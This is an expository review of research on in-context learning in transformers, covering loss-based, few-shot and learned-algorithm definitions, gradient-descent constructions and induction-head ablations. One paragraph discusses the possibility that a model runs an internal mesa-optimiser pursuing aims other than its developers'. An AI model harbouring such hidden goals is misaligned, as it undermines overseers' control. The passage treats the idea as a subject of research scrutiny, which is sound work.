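Two models can have the same token-loss difference even when one predicts better throughout the context. For example, a hypothetical model might have a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, while a second has 2.4 and 2.0. Both have a difference of 0.4 nats, but the second model predicts the 50th token better than the first predicts the 500th.

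The second model's 0.4 nats was probably also harder to achieve, because text is partly unpredictable and some loss is unavoidable. Suppose no predictor could get below 1.8 nats at either position. The first model then started 1.2 nats above the limit and removed a third of that excess, while the second started 0.6 nats above it and removed two thirds. Nobody can make this correction in practice, because the true limit for natural text is unknown. Olsson and colleagues make the same point about training. A model's loss at the 50th token keeps improving, so a constant difference may hide new mechanisms that the model needs to keep gaining 0.4 nats from a better starting point.

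The constancy also results partly from where the measurement starts. The definition counts all use of context, including use of the first ten tokens. In the models of Kaplan and colleagues, size made little difference to the loss at the first token. If the same is true here, a score measured from the first token to the 500th would show larger models gaining more, because it would include the tokens over which their advantage develops. The finding that other starting points give similar results presumably holds only for starting points beyond the first few tokens.

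The fall in loss also varies among transformers and is not fixed at 0.4 nats. Kapl and colleagues compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard network with 36 layers. Another was a looped network, which applies a block of eight layers twice, so its input passes through 36 layers but only 28 are distinct. The third started small and grew to 36 layers during training by duplicating some of them. Loss fell more in the looped and grown models than in the standard one, but both were worse at predicting early tokens, especially the first eight. The looped model gained more from context than the standard model, but its loss was still higher at the end of the sequence. The grown model caught up with the standard model at around the 1,000th token and was better after that.

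Damage to a model can also raise the score. When Olsson and colleagues disabled attention heads in small attention-only models, removing most of the non-induction heads increased in-context learning by their measure. They suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of the language or the context, so an ablation that destroys the first route leaves more for the context to contribute. Suppose an ablation raises the loss at the 50th token from 2.4 to 2.7 nats and the loss at the 500th from 2.0 to 2.1. The model has become worse at both positions, but its token-loss difference has grown from 0.4 to 0.6 nats.

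Anyone who reports the difference should also report the two losses, because a change in the difference doesn't show which loss changed.

### Generality and its cost

Olsson and colleagues concede that the score does not isolate any specific behaviour. A model that gains 0.4 nats mostly by repeating names gets the same score as one that gains 0.4 nats mostly by following the subject. Olsson and colleagues reply that they intended the measure to be general.

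Falling loss over the context is a good definition for studying how much a model gains from context overall, or when in training that gain appears. It is much weaker for studying what produces a particular behaviour, because the average weights each behaviour by how often it occurs in the text and how much it changes the loss. If one token in 10,000 is the answer in a list of worked examples, and a model's loss on these tokens falls from 4 nats to zero, the average falls by 0.0004 nats, a thousandth of the usual difference in loss between early and late tokens. A model could therefore acquire all of the few-shot ability that made GPT-3 famous with almost no change in the score. Olsson and colleagues similarly observe that the emergence of arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on training loss.

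Under this definition, the experimenter still has to choose the text, though not the tasks. Computer code and legal boilerplate repeat themselves far more than short news items do, so copying should lower the loss more on them. Olsson and colleagues trained their first set of small models on web pages, books and about 10% Python code, then trained another set only on books and saw the same overall pattern. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the first mix of text, but the size of the drop in loss still depends on both the model and the text.

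Researchers can recover some of the detail by looking at individual tokens. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the sudden rise in its score. The model had become much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". The researchers offer this one passage only as an illustration, but the same approach works on a large scale. An experimenter can compute the token-loss difference separately for tokens the model could have copied from earlier in the text and for those it could not.

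The three models of Kapl and colleagues provide a small test of whether a general score is a useful guide to particular tasks. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the looped model beat the standard one at every number of worked examples they tried. Its token-loss difference was therefore a better guide to the result than its loss, which was worse than the standard model's throughout. But the standard model had almost caught up by eight examples. If the looped model were simply better at learning from its prompt, its lead should have grown with more examples, as the grown model's lead did.

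## A learned learning procedure as the definition

The learned-procedure definition requires the network to run a procedure for learning from examples, which researchers often call a meta-learned algorithm. It is stricter than definitions based on answering few-shot prompts well or predicting late tokens better than early ones, because a model can do either regardless of its internal mechanism.

The best reason for a stricter definition is that knowing a model's algorithm lets us predict its behavior. If a model fits a straight line to its examples by a known method, we can work out how it will respond to new examples, including ones that will mislead it. Few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks is much weaker evidence of how the model will do on a twentieth.

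The idea comes from Brown and colleagues' explanation of GPT-3, which describes training as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner loop. The loops are connected because a single training sequence sometimes repeats a sub-task. For example, when a web page lists French words with their English translations, a model that works out the pattern from the first few pairs will have a lower loss on the rest, so training favours weights that let it do this.

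### Three claims behind "meta-learned"

Calling an ability "meta-learned" can mean that it came from training over many tasks, that the network runs an identifiable learning algorithm such as least squares or gradient descent, or that the model can learn tasks it wasn't trained on. People who use the word may mean all three, but each can be true without the others.

A network trained on a thousand mappings between countries and nonsense words might store them all and use the examples in the prompt only to pick one. Its ability would come from training over many tasks, but it would fail on a new mapping. An engineer could also set a network's weights by hand so that it runs gradient descent on its prompt, which would give it a learning algorithm that did not come from training. A third network might learn new tasks well by a method that nobody manages to identify.

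The claims also need different evidence. An experimenter varies the training data to find out where an ability comes from, and withholds some tasks from training to test whether a model can learn something new. Identifying the algorithm a model uses is harder, because many algorithms give the same answers on most prompts.

### Images with fixed labels

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) studied where in-context learning comes from. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence consisted of eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and a ninth image whose label the model had to predict.

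Earlier meta-learning experiments typically reshuffled the labels for every sequence, which forced the network to read them from the context. Chan and colleagues instead kept each character's label the same in most of their training runs. The model could therefore answer from memory, which they call in-weights learning, or find the same character earlier in the sequence and use the label next to it. Both methods worked on what they call bursty sequences, in which the final image's character also appeared three times in the context. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random and the context rarely helped.

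Only the tests separated the two methods. To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the model four drawings each of two characters it had never seen. They assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters at random in each sequence, so the model could not answer from memory. They compared only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, so guessing would score 50%. To test in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but left the final image's character out of the context. On this test, guessing would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

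Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. With that share held at 90%, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did increasing it to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the images. In-context learning also became stronger when a character had several possible labels, or when the model saw varied drawings of it rather than one repeated image. The effect of varied drawings surprised Chan and colleagues, since variation makes the problem harder. The variation apparently hampered memorising more than it hampered use of the context.

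When all characters were equally common, no model did well at both learning from context and remembering characters. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the k-th most common character proportional to 1/k^α. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the model did well on the in-context test and remembered the ten most common characters, but it never memorised the rare ones. With 12,800 characters, the top ten account for about 29% of all draws, which is presumably enough for the model to learn their labels, while the many rare characters still make it useful to read the context.

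These results complicate the claim that in-context learning comes from training over many tasks. The standard runs had effectively only one task, naming characters whose labels never changed, and in-context learning still appeared. Training had to provide sequences in which reading the context was easier than memorising the labels. This matters for language models because ordinary text is not a series of reshuffled tasks either.

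The evidence that the models could learn something new is fairly good, because the characters and their pairing with the labels were new, although the labels 0 and 1 had occurred in training. But the experiments don't identify an algorithm. A model could pass the in-context test by finding the most similar image in the context and copying its label. Some models also lost part of the ability as training went on, as did the Omniglot models in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), which were given only two examples per context.

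### Linear functions

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact definition. A model can learn a class of functions in context if, given examples of some function f from that class and a new input x, its average error in predicting f(x) is below a chosen limit. The definition applies to the finished model, however it was trained, so a network with hand-set weights could qualify. The paper distinguishes this from the broader notion that Olsson and colleagues measured by falling loss.

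Their main class was linear functions of 20 numbers:

f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Every prompt had new weights w and new inputs, all drawn from a normal distribution. A transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters learned to predict each output from the pairs before it. It trained for 500,000 steps on 64 prompts at a time, for a total of 32 million different functions. The training data contained no text.

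A linear function of 20 numbers has 20 unknown weights, so 20 noise-free examples are enough to determine it. Least squares, the standard method, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the examples, and its prediction error falls to zero after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

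Garg and colleagues tested whether memorization could explain this. If the model had stored all 32 million weight vectors from training and always used the best one, its error would have been about 0.2. They then trained a model on only 10,000 weight vectors. The best of these would give an error of about 0.5, yet the model did nearly as well as the original. This is strong evidence that the network wasn't just selecting from functions in its training data.

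It is less clear how far the ability extends beyond the training data. When the example inputs all had one pattern of positive and negative signs and the final input had another, the model's error was only 0.004 after 40 examples. But the error rose to 0.30 when Garg and colleagues shrank the inputs to a third of their size, and to 0.58 when they tripled them. Least squares would have made no error in either case, so the model had learned something that behaves like least squares only over a limited range.

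"New" therefore always means new relative to some training distribution. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) builds this into its definition. It defines in-context learning as a setting in which a black-box function approximates the posterior predictive distribution, the probability of each possible output given the examples and the new input. That distribution depends on which functions were likely before any examples arrived, and ordinary training fixes these expectations in the weights. To make those expectations adjustable, Zhu and colleagues placed 20 related data sets in the prompt before the one of interest. On linear regression, a small transformer trained this way came very close to the exact Bayesian answer when the test functions came from the range used in training. Outside that range, with few examples of the target function, it was more robust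 than a standard Bayesian method that had to infer the same expectations from the same data.

Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on harder classes, including decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used method for learning trees. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which were all that mattered in these trees. The transformer had evidently learned to learn decision trees, which supported two of the claims behind "meta-learned". But nobody could say what method it used, so the claim about an identifiable algorithm remained open.

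### Which algorithm fits the predictions

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the method a transformer uses to learn linear functions in context. They compared the transformer's predictions with those of several textbook algorithms given the same examples.

The comparison works because algorithms make different predictions for some inputs. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. Least squares finds the line y = 2x and predicts 6. Ridge regression adds a penalty λw² on the slope w, which pulls it towards zero. With λ = 1, the slope is 10/6 and the prediction is 5. Copying the output of the nearest example gives 4.

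The main experiments used linear functions of eight numbers and a transformer with 16 layers. For almost any number of examples, the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of least squares was less than 0.01. Ridge regression, one step of gradient descent and averaging over nearest neighbours all matched the transformer's predictions less closely.

The most informative cases had fewer than eight examples, so many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. With the single example x = (1, 0), y = 3, for instance, the weights could be (3, 0) or (3, 100). The usual form of least squares gives the smallest vector that fits, here (3, 0), and the transformer's predictions consistently matched those of the smallest vector. Akyürek and colleagues suggest this is because the weights of the training functions were drawn from a distribution centered on zero, which makes small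 weights the best guess when more than one vector fits the examples.

To test this, they added noise to the outputs. The best predictor is then ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of the weights. More noise requires a larger penalty because the examples are less reliable. At every noise level they tried, the ridge regression that best fitted the transformer's predictions had this value of λ. The result is consistent with the account of in-context learning as approximate Bayesian prediction, but it describes what the network computes, not how.

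Networks with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. So even on one simple problem, the algorithm that best describes in-context learning depends on the size of the network.

Two algorithms can produce the same predictions by different steps. For example, least squares has an exact formula, but repeated gradient descent from zero reaches the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities that these methods would need along the way from a trained network's internal vectors. On a problem with four inputs, the sum of each input times its output became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, in the expected order. Probes were significantly worse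 at recovering the sum from a control network that had trained on a single fixed function and so had nothing to learn from its prompt.

This evidence is suggestive, and Akyürek and colleagues call it preliminary. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Both gradient descent and the exact formula involve these quantities, so finding them doesn't distinguish between the two. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) later argued that transformers use a faster family of methods, which rely on the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

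### One gradient step as an attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made the most specific claim about the algorithm. They showed that a single simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and then that training finds nearly the same weights.

Gradient descent is also how developers train the networks themselves. It measures how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. For N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a linear model with weights W, the loss is:

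L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its gradient is:

(1/N) Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Now start from W = 0. The term in brackets becomes −yᵢ, and a step with learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, subtracts η times the gradient. The new weights are:

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ

To predict the output for a new input x_q, multiply it by these weights:

ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

An attention head computes something very similar. It produces a key and a value for each earlier token and a query for the current one. The match between the query and a key determines how much of the corresponding value the head brings to the current position. In a standard transformer, a function called the softmax first turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left it out, which gives linear attention:

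output = Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ·query)

If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the outputs yᵢ and the query is x_q, this is the gradient-descent prediction apart from the constant factor η/N, which the layer's output weights can supply. (In the paper's version, the values carry a minus sign that a final step reverses.) The network computes the prediction directly, without forming or storing the new weights W.

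With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.4, the formula gives:

ŷ = (0.4/2) × (2 × 1 × x_q + 4 × 2 × x_q) = 0.2 × 10x_q = 2x_q

This is the right line only because η = 0.4 suits these points. If the examples were (1, 2) and (3, 6), which lie on the same line, the same learning rate would give 4x_q. A single layer's learning rate is fixed in its weights, so training can only set it to a value that works well on average.

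Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear-attention layer on linear functions of ten numbers, with ten examples per prompt. The layer had the same loss as one gradient step with the best learning rate, and its predictions were almost identical. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones so closely that averaging the two sets worked equally well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the layer and the gradient step got worse together. Identifying the algorithm is valuable because it lets researchers predict such failures as well as successes.

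The match is looser for deeper networks. Two-layer and five-layer models did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues used a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step so that later steps make faster progress. For five layers, they tuned a learning rate and a second constant for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked with the simple rescaling. An algorithm with ten adjustable constants is also easier to fit to a network's behaviour than one with a single constant, so the evidence is weaker for GD++ than for the single step. With the softmax restored, the networks still resembled gradient descent, though less closely.

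The single-layer result seems to conflict with that of Akyürek and colleagues, who found that one gradient step described their one-layer transformers poorly. The results probably differ because the prompts were formatted differently. Von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its output into one token. Akyürek and colleagues used separate tokens, as ordinary text does, and a single layer can hardly both pair inputs with outputs and compare them with the new input. When von Oswald and colleagues switched to separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer appeared to copy each output next to its input, and its second layer appeared to perform the gradient step.

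One step is also far too inaccurate to explain the performance of Garg and colleagues' model. One of their baselines estimates the weights by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the examples, which is the formula above with η = 1. For d normally distributed inputs, the expected error of a single step with the best possible learning rate is (d + 1)/(N + d + 1) on their scale. With 20 inputs and 40 examples, this error is 21/61, or about 0.34. Their transformer's error was 0.0006, so it must have done much more than take one step, as expected of a 12-layer network.

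### Gradient descent or match-and-copy

The same formula can also describe a much simpler operation. Suppose that the example inputs are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Then xᵢ·xⱼ is 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. Set η = N and let the new input be a repeat of the k-th example. Every term in the sum vanishes except one:

ŷ = Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_k) = y_k

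If the prompt is "Greece: wug, China: zop, Greece:", and Greece is represented as (1, 0) and China as (0, 1), the layer gives the earlier Greece example a weight of 1 and the China example a weight of 0. It therefore outputs the vector for "wug", the label of the matching example. An induction head does roughly the same thing.

On a prompt with orthonormal inputs, matching and copying is still a step of gradient descent. That one step reduces the loss on the examples to zero and gives the same weights as least squares. It is therefore correct to describe the network's computation on this prompt as gradient descent, as least squares, or as matching and copying.

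This helps explain why von Oswald and colleagues relate their mechanism to induction heads in two ways. Their introduction says it "significantly differs" from copying by induction heads, while their abstract suggests that induction heads could be a "specific case" of it. Both can be right, because the formula covers copying as a special case but does something else when inputs overlap. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and an input of 3, the gradient step predicts 6, whereas a head that only copied would return 2 or 4.

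The two descriptions can therefore differ only on prompts whose inputs partly resemble one another. Many few-shot prompts in language may be closer to the orthonormal case, with distinct words as inputs and a limited set of labels. On such prompts, describing the process as gradient descent may add little to describing it as matching.

The layer's answer also depends heavily on how the network represents its inputs. If Italy has a vector at right angles to those for Greece and China, the formula returns zero and the model has no answer. If earlier parts of the network represent countries by continent, Italy's vector matches Greece's and the layer returns "wug". Von Oswald and colleagues show that a transformer can transform its inputs in this way if its other standard component, which processes one position at a time, comes before the attention layer. The gradient step then fits a linear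 model to the transformed inputs, which was enough to learn sine waves from examples. But much of the result then depends on representations the network acquired in training rather than on the learning algorithm. They expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and whether the findings apply to language models at all is a separate dispute.

### The broad definition

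Lampinen and colleagues count any meta-learned use of context that non-trivially lowers later loss as in-context learning. Their definition keeps the outer loop but drops the other requirements. The network doesn't have to run any particular algorithm, and how well it handles new tasks is something to measure rather than a requirement.

They give a precise meaning to the requirement that context should help non-trivially. Imagine two ideal predictors. One sees only the current observation o_t and its position t in the sequence, while the other sees every observation so far. The context matters if the one with more information has the lower expected loss:

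E[L(π*(o₁, …, o_t))] < E[L(π*(o_t, t))]

Here π* is the best way of choosing a prediction or action from the information given. The paper prints the two sides in reverse, which gives the predictor without context the lower loss. This must be a mistake, because the paper's previous sentence describes the predictor with context as the better one. The printed version also can't be true, since an ideal predictor can ignore information that doesn't help. The definition includes the position t to exclude cases where every sequence is the same. If every sequence runs 1, 2, 3, 4, the position alone determines the next item and there is nothing to learn from context.

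Under this definition, very simple abilities count as in-context learning. In one memory task, a network receives a vector at the first step and has to reproduce it after a delay. A network trained on this task can generalise to vectors it has never seen, so in a minimal sense it has learned something new from its context. Subject-verb agreement also counts. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", a model has to keep track of "boys" to predict "feed" rather than "feeds". Small recurrent networks could already do this in 1991.

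The argument for a broad definition is that these abilities all come from the same kind of training and may share parts of the network. Copying a repeated word could be an early component of copying a label from an example. Different uses of context could also interfere with one another. For instance, models sometimes ignore deliberately reversed labels in a prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that more basic associations between labels and familiar tasks might interfere. A definition limited to worked examples would make such connections easy to miss. Evidence for shared parts is mixed so far. Davidson and others (2025), cited by Lampinen and colleagues, found that the attention heads behind function vectors overlapped somewhat between instructions and examples but were mostly different.

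The obvious objection is that the term no longer refers to a single phenomenon to explain. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition "may seem to render the term vacuous". They reply that a model clearly learns something if it reads the definition of an invented word and then uses it correctly, and that working out which new character a pronoun refers to is only slightly different.

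That is a fair defence of the word "learning", but it doesn't show that the abilities have a common explanation. A full account of how a network makes verbs agree with their subjects would explain one kind of in-context learning in the broad sense, but might not help explain how a network fits a linear function. Recurrent networks never rose above chance on Chan and colleagues' in-context test, yet on the broad definition they have had in-context learning for decades. These statements are compatible because they are about different abilities, so anyone proposing a mechanism would have to say which ability it is meant to explain.

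Behrouz and colleagues stretch the term further, to the property of "having multiple nested levels" of learning. They also regard attention as the solution to a regression problem over the tokens in the context. On that view, any transformer runs a learning algorithm simply because of its architecture, so finding one in a trained model would not be a discovery. The single-layer result of von Oswald and colleagues is interesting because training could have given the layer quite different weights, but they ended up close to the ones that carry out gradient descent.

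Lampinen and colleagues recover some of the lost distinctions by proposing to measure how far each ability generalises. They would test whether a model can learn something truly new, learn the same thing from either examples or instructions, and apply what it has learned in a different form, such as using a function on fractions after seeing it only on whole numbers. Verb agreement would presumably do poorly on these tests, and the "wug" mapping would do rather better. The broad definition is therefore useful for comparing abilities and looking for connections between them. A researcher making a claim about mechanism still needs to name a narrower ability, and the strict definition has the advantage of requiring evidence about the procedure itself.

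## Which attention heads matter under each measure

The best-known claim about the mechanism of in-context learning is that induction heads produce most of it. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized this in 2022 for transformers of every size, using the falling-loss definition, and called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Later researchers disabled induction heads and measured few-shot accuracy instead. Some found a large effect and others almost none.

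### The two-head circuit

When an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after "Mrs Dursley … Mrs", completing the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B], it depends on a second head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head. If each word is one token, the circuit works like this:

1. The previous-token head copies information from each token to the next one, so the position of "Dursley" now also holds a record that "Mrs" came before it.
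2. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head looks for a position whose record matches the current token. It finds "Dursley" and attends to it.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" into the prediction for the next token.

The first step must finish before the second begins, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers. A and B can be any tokens, including a pair that never occurred together in training, so the circuit isn't a table of memorised word pairs. GPT-2 also seems to have a variant in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head attends one place further along.

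This kind of copying could not produce the answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that large models also run a fuzzy version, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], in which A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in the same way.

The induction head circuit had been worked out in detail only for small models without MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process one position at a time. For larger models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the probability of predicting that token next (copying).

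*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by an interpretability researcher, distinguishes the mechanistic definition from the behavioural one and warns against treating them as interchangeable. A head in a large model can pass the behavioural test without using the two-head circuit. The test's random tokens also remove every regularity except repetition, so a head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may perform induction on the test because nothing else helps. The test can also miss heads. In a comment on the post, its author reported that some heads in the smallest GPT-2 depend heavily on distant context but score low as induction heads.

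The ablation studies discussed below all select induction heads by behaviour, specifically by a certain attention pattern on random tokens. Their findings about whether induction heads matter therefore apply to heads with that pattern.

### Six arguments for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training and made six arguments. They rated how well each argument supports the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning. A dash means they gave no rating.

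| Argument | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A change of architecture shifts both together | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Disabling induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | – |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
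| The known circuit ought to help with later tokens | Weak | – | – |
| Small and large models behave alike | – | – | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" makes a stronger case that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning than that they account for most of it. It rates the evidence for some contribution as strong in small models, both attention-only and with MLPs, and moderate in large ones.

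The argument from timing concerns an abrupt change early in training, called the phase change. The token-loss difference rises to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads form in the same window. In the largest models, this is only 1–2% of the way through training. The loss curve also has its only visible bump there. Since that curve averages over many thousands of tokens, a bump implies a widespread change in the model's predictions. The one-layer model, which gains little from context, never forms induction heads and has no bump.

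More than 75% of the final token-loss difference appears during the phase change, but induction heads may not produce all of that share. The model might be learning then to combine heads from different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that need the same skill. The timing is also less precise for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each. They add that the case for induction heads is stronger during the phase change than at the end of training, because new mechanisms could take over later without changing the score.

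To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of two. In these "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the current position's key and the previous one's:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key at "Dursley" now includes information from "Mrs", so a head can match on "Mrs" without a previous-token head. With this change, the one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model did so earlier than usual.

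Olsson and colleagues found that the results fitted their hypothesis, not the alternative that induction heads are only one of several major causes. Under that alternative, part of the improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, but leave open what else large models use. However, smeared keys give every head direct access to the previous token, which could help mechanisms other than induction.

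The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablations that disabled the attention heads of the small models one at a time and measured how the token-loss difference changed. In the attention-only models, almost all of the difference came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Results for models with MLP layers are harder to interpret, because some of the benefit may come from attention and MLP layers working together, and removing a head disrupts that too. In one exception, disabling an induction head in the six-layer model with MLP layers changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction. Removing one head at a time can also hide a head's importance if another head does the same job.

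Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so their case for these models depends on timing, examples and similarity to small models. The training curves look alike at every size above one layer, but the researchers point out that a larger model has more heads and can support mechanisms that a small one can't.

An induction head uses the earlier text as a set of examples, finds the nearest one and copies what came next. More text means more examples, so its predictions should improve later in the context. This known circuit makes it very likely that induction heads contribute to falling loss, but it doesn't show how much.

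### From falling loss to tasks and optimisers

The arguments from timing, architecture and ablation measure in-context learning by loss, while the argument from abstract behaviour uses something closer to the few-shot definition. Olsson and colleagues chose three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that pass the behavioural test and examined what else they do. One mostly copies text. Another matches versions of a sentence in English, French and German, attending to the word that should come next in meaning even where the word order differs.

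The third head works on a few-shot classification task with lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number shows whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention goes to earlier lines of the correct type. Evenly spread attention would put about a quarter there, since each line's type is chosen at random from four. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests that one might even think of the head as learning a simple function in context.

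These examples make the fuzzy version of induction plausible, but they come from observing attention, and Olsson and colleagues did not ablate any of the three heads in the large model. The translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, against 0.85 for prefix matching, and they suspect that later layers have to process its output. The same claim about "in-context learning" thus rests on strong evidence about loss in small models and suggestive evidence about tasks in a large one. Olsson and colleagues say openly that they are moving from one conception to the other. But many readers took the claim to be about few-shot learning, and Yin and Steinhardt cite the paper as a source of the prevailing view that induction heads drive few-shot learning.

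Olsson and colleagues switch to the learned-procedure definition when they discuss safety. They mention the worry that in-context learning might involve mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model runs its own optimisation algorithm during use. Such an algorithm might pursue something other than what the developers trained the model for. They report that induction heads seem to be the main mechanism of in-context learning, at least in small models, and that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers".

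None of the six arguments tests for an internal optimiser, so they are weak evidence against one. The score for attention on random tokens and the average fall in loss would look much the same with or without it. The contrast between such an optimiser and induction heads is also less sharp than it appears. The single-layer construction by von Oswald and colleagues shows that matching and copying is itself a step of gradient descent when the inputs are orthonormal.

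### Ablations on few-shot tasks

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They measured its accuracy on 14 language tasks with zero, one or five examples. Disabling every head in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the loss was to that head's output. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important.

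Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were removed. The heads that remained longest also tended to score well on prefix matching. Removing the least important 20% barely reduced the model's total prefix-matching score, which fell steeply only after 40%. Copying was much less concentrated in the important heads, since even unimportant ones did some of it.

Bansal and colleagues take this overlap as support for the idea that induction heads do more than literal copying. But the overlap doesn't show that these heads are useful because of their induction behaviour. Heads that were important with no examples also tended to be important with five (a rank correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.41 between one and five examples), so part of the importance score reflects how much a head matters to the task in general. Yin and Steinhardt cite the study as showing that removing induction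 heads lowers few-shot accuracy, but Bansal and colleagues never removed induction heads as a group.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching and mean-ablated the top 1% and 3%. These are about 10 and 31 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

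Some of their tasks were abstract patterns with meaningless labels. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo" and a random sequence such as "Z E W F" has the label "Bar". In a word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", while a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The query never shared a word pair with the examples in a way that would let the model match it literally. Guessing scores 50%. These were the accuracies, in per cent, with ten examples:

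| Model and task | No ablation | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

The 31.6-point drop in the first row is the "~32%" in the paper's abstract. At 3%, performance on the same task fell by almost 40 points, to near chance. The effect was smaller in InternLM2-20B, but induction heads still mattered much more than random ones.

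Crosbie and Shutova also tested classification tasks, measuring the gain from ten examples over none. In Llama-3-8B, ablating 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8% on classifying sentences as subjective or objective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On SST-2, a sentiment task, it made the model perform worse with examples than without. On hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference between ablating induction heads and random heads. On most tasks, ablating induction heads hurt ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy, so the ablation wasn't just damaging the model generally.

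### Separating induction heads from function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt asked whether effects like these come from induction. They compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. A head's induction score was its average attention to the correct earlier token in a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. They computed FV scores on 26 tasks from Todd and colleagues and tested on the other 11 plus eight new tasks, so none of the 19 test tasks was used to select heads.

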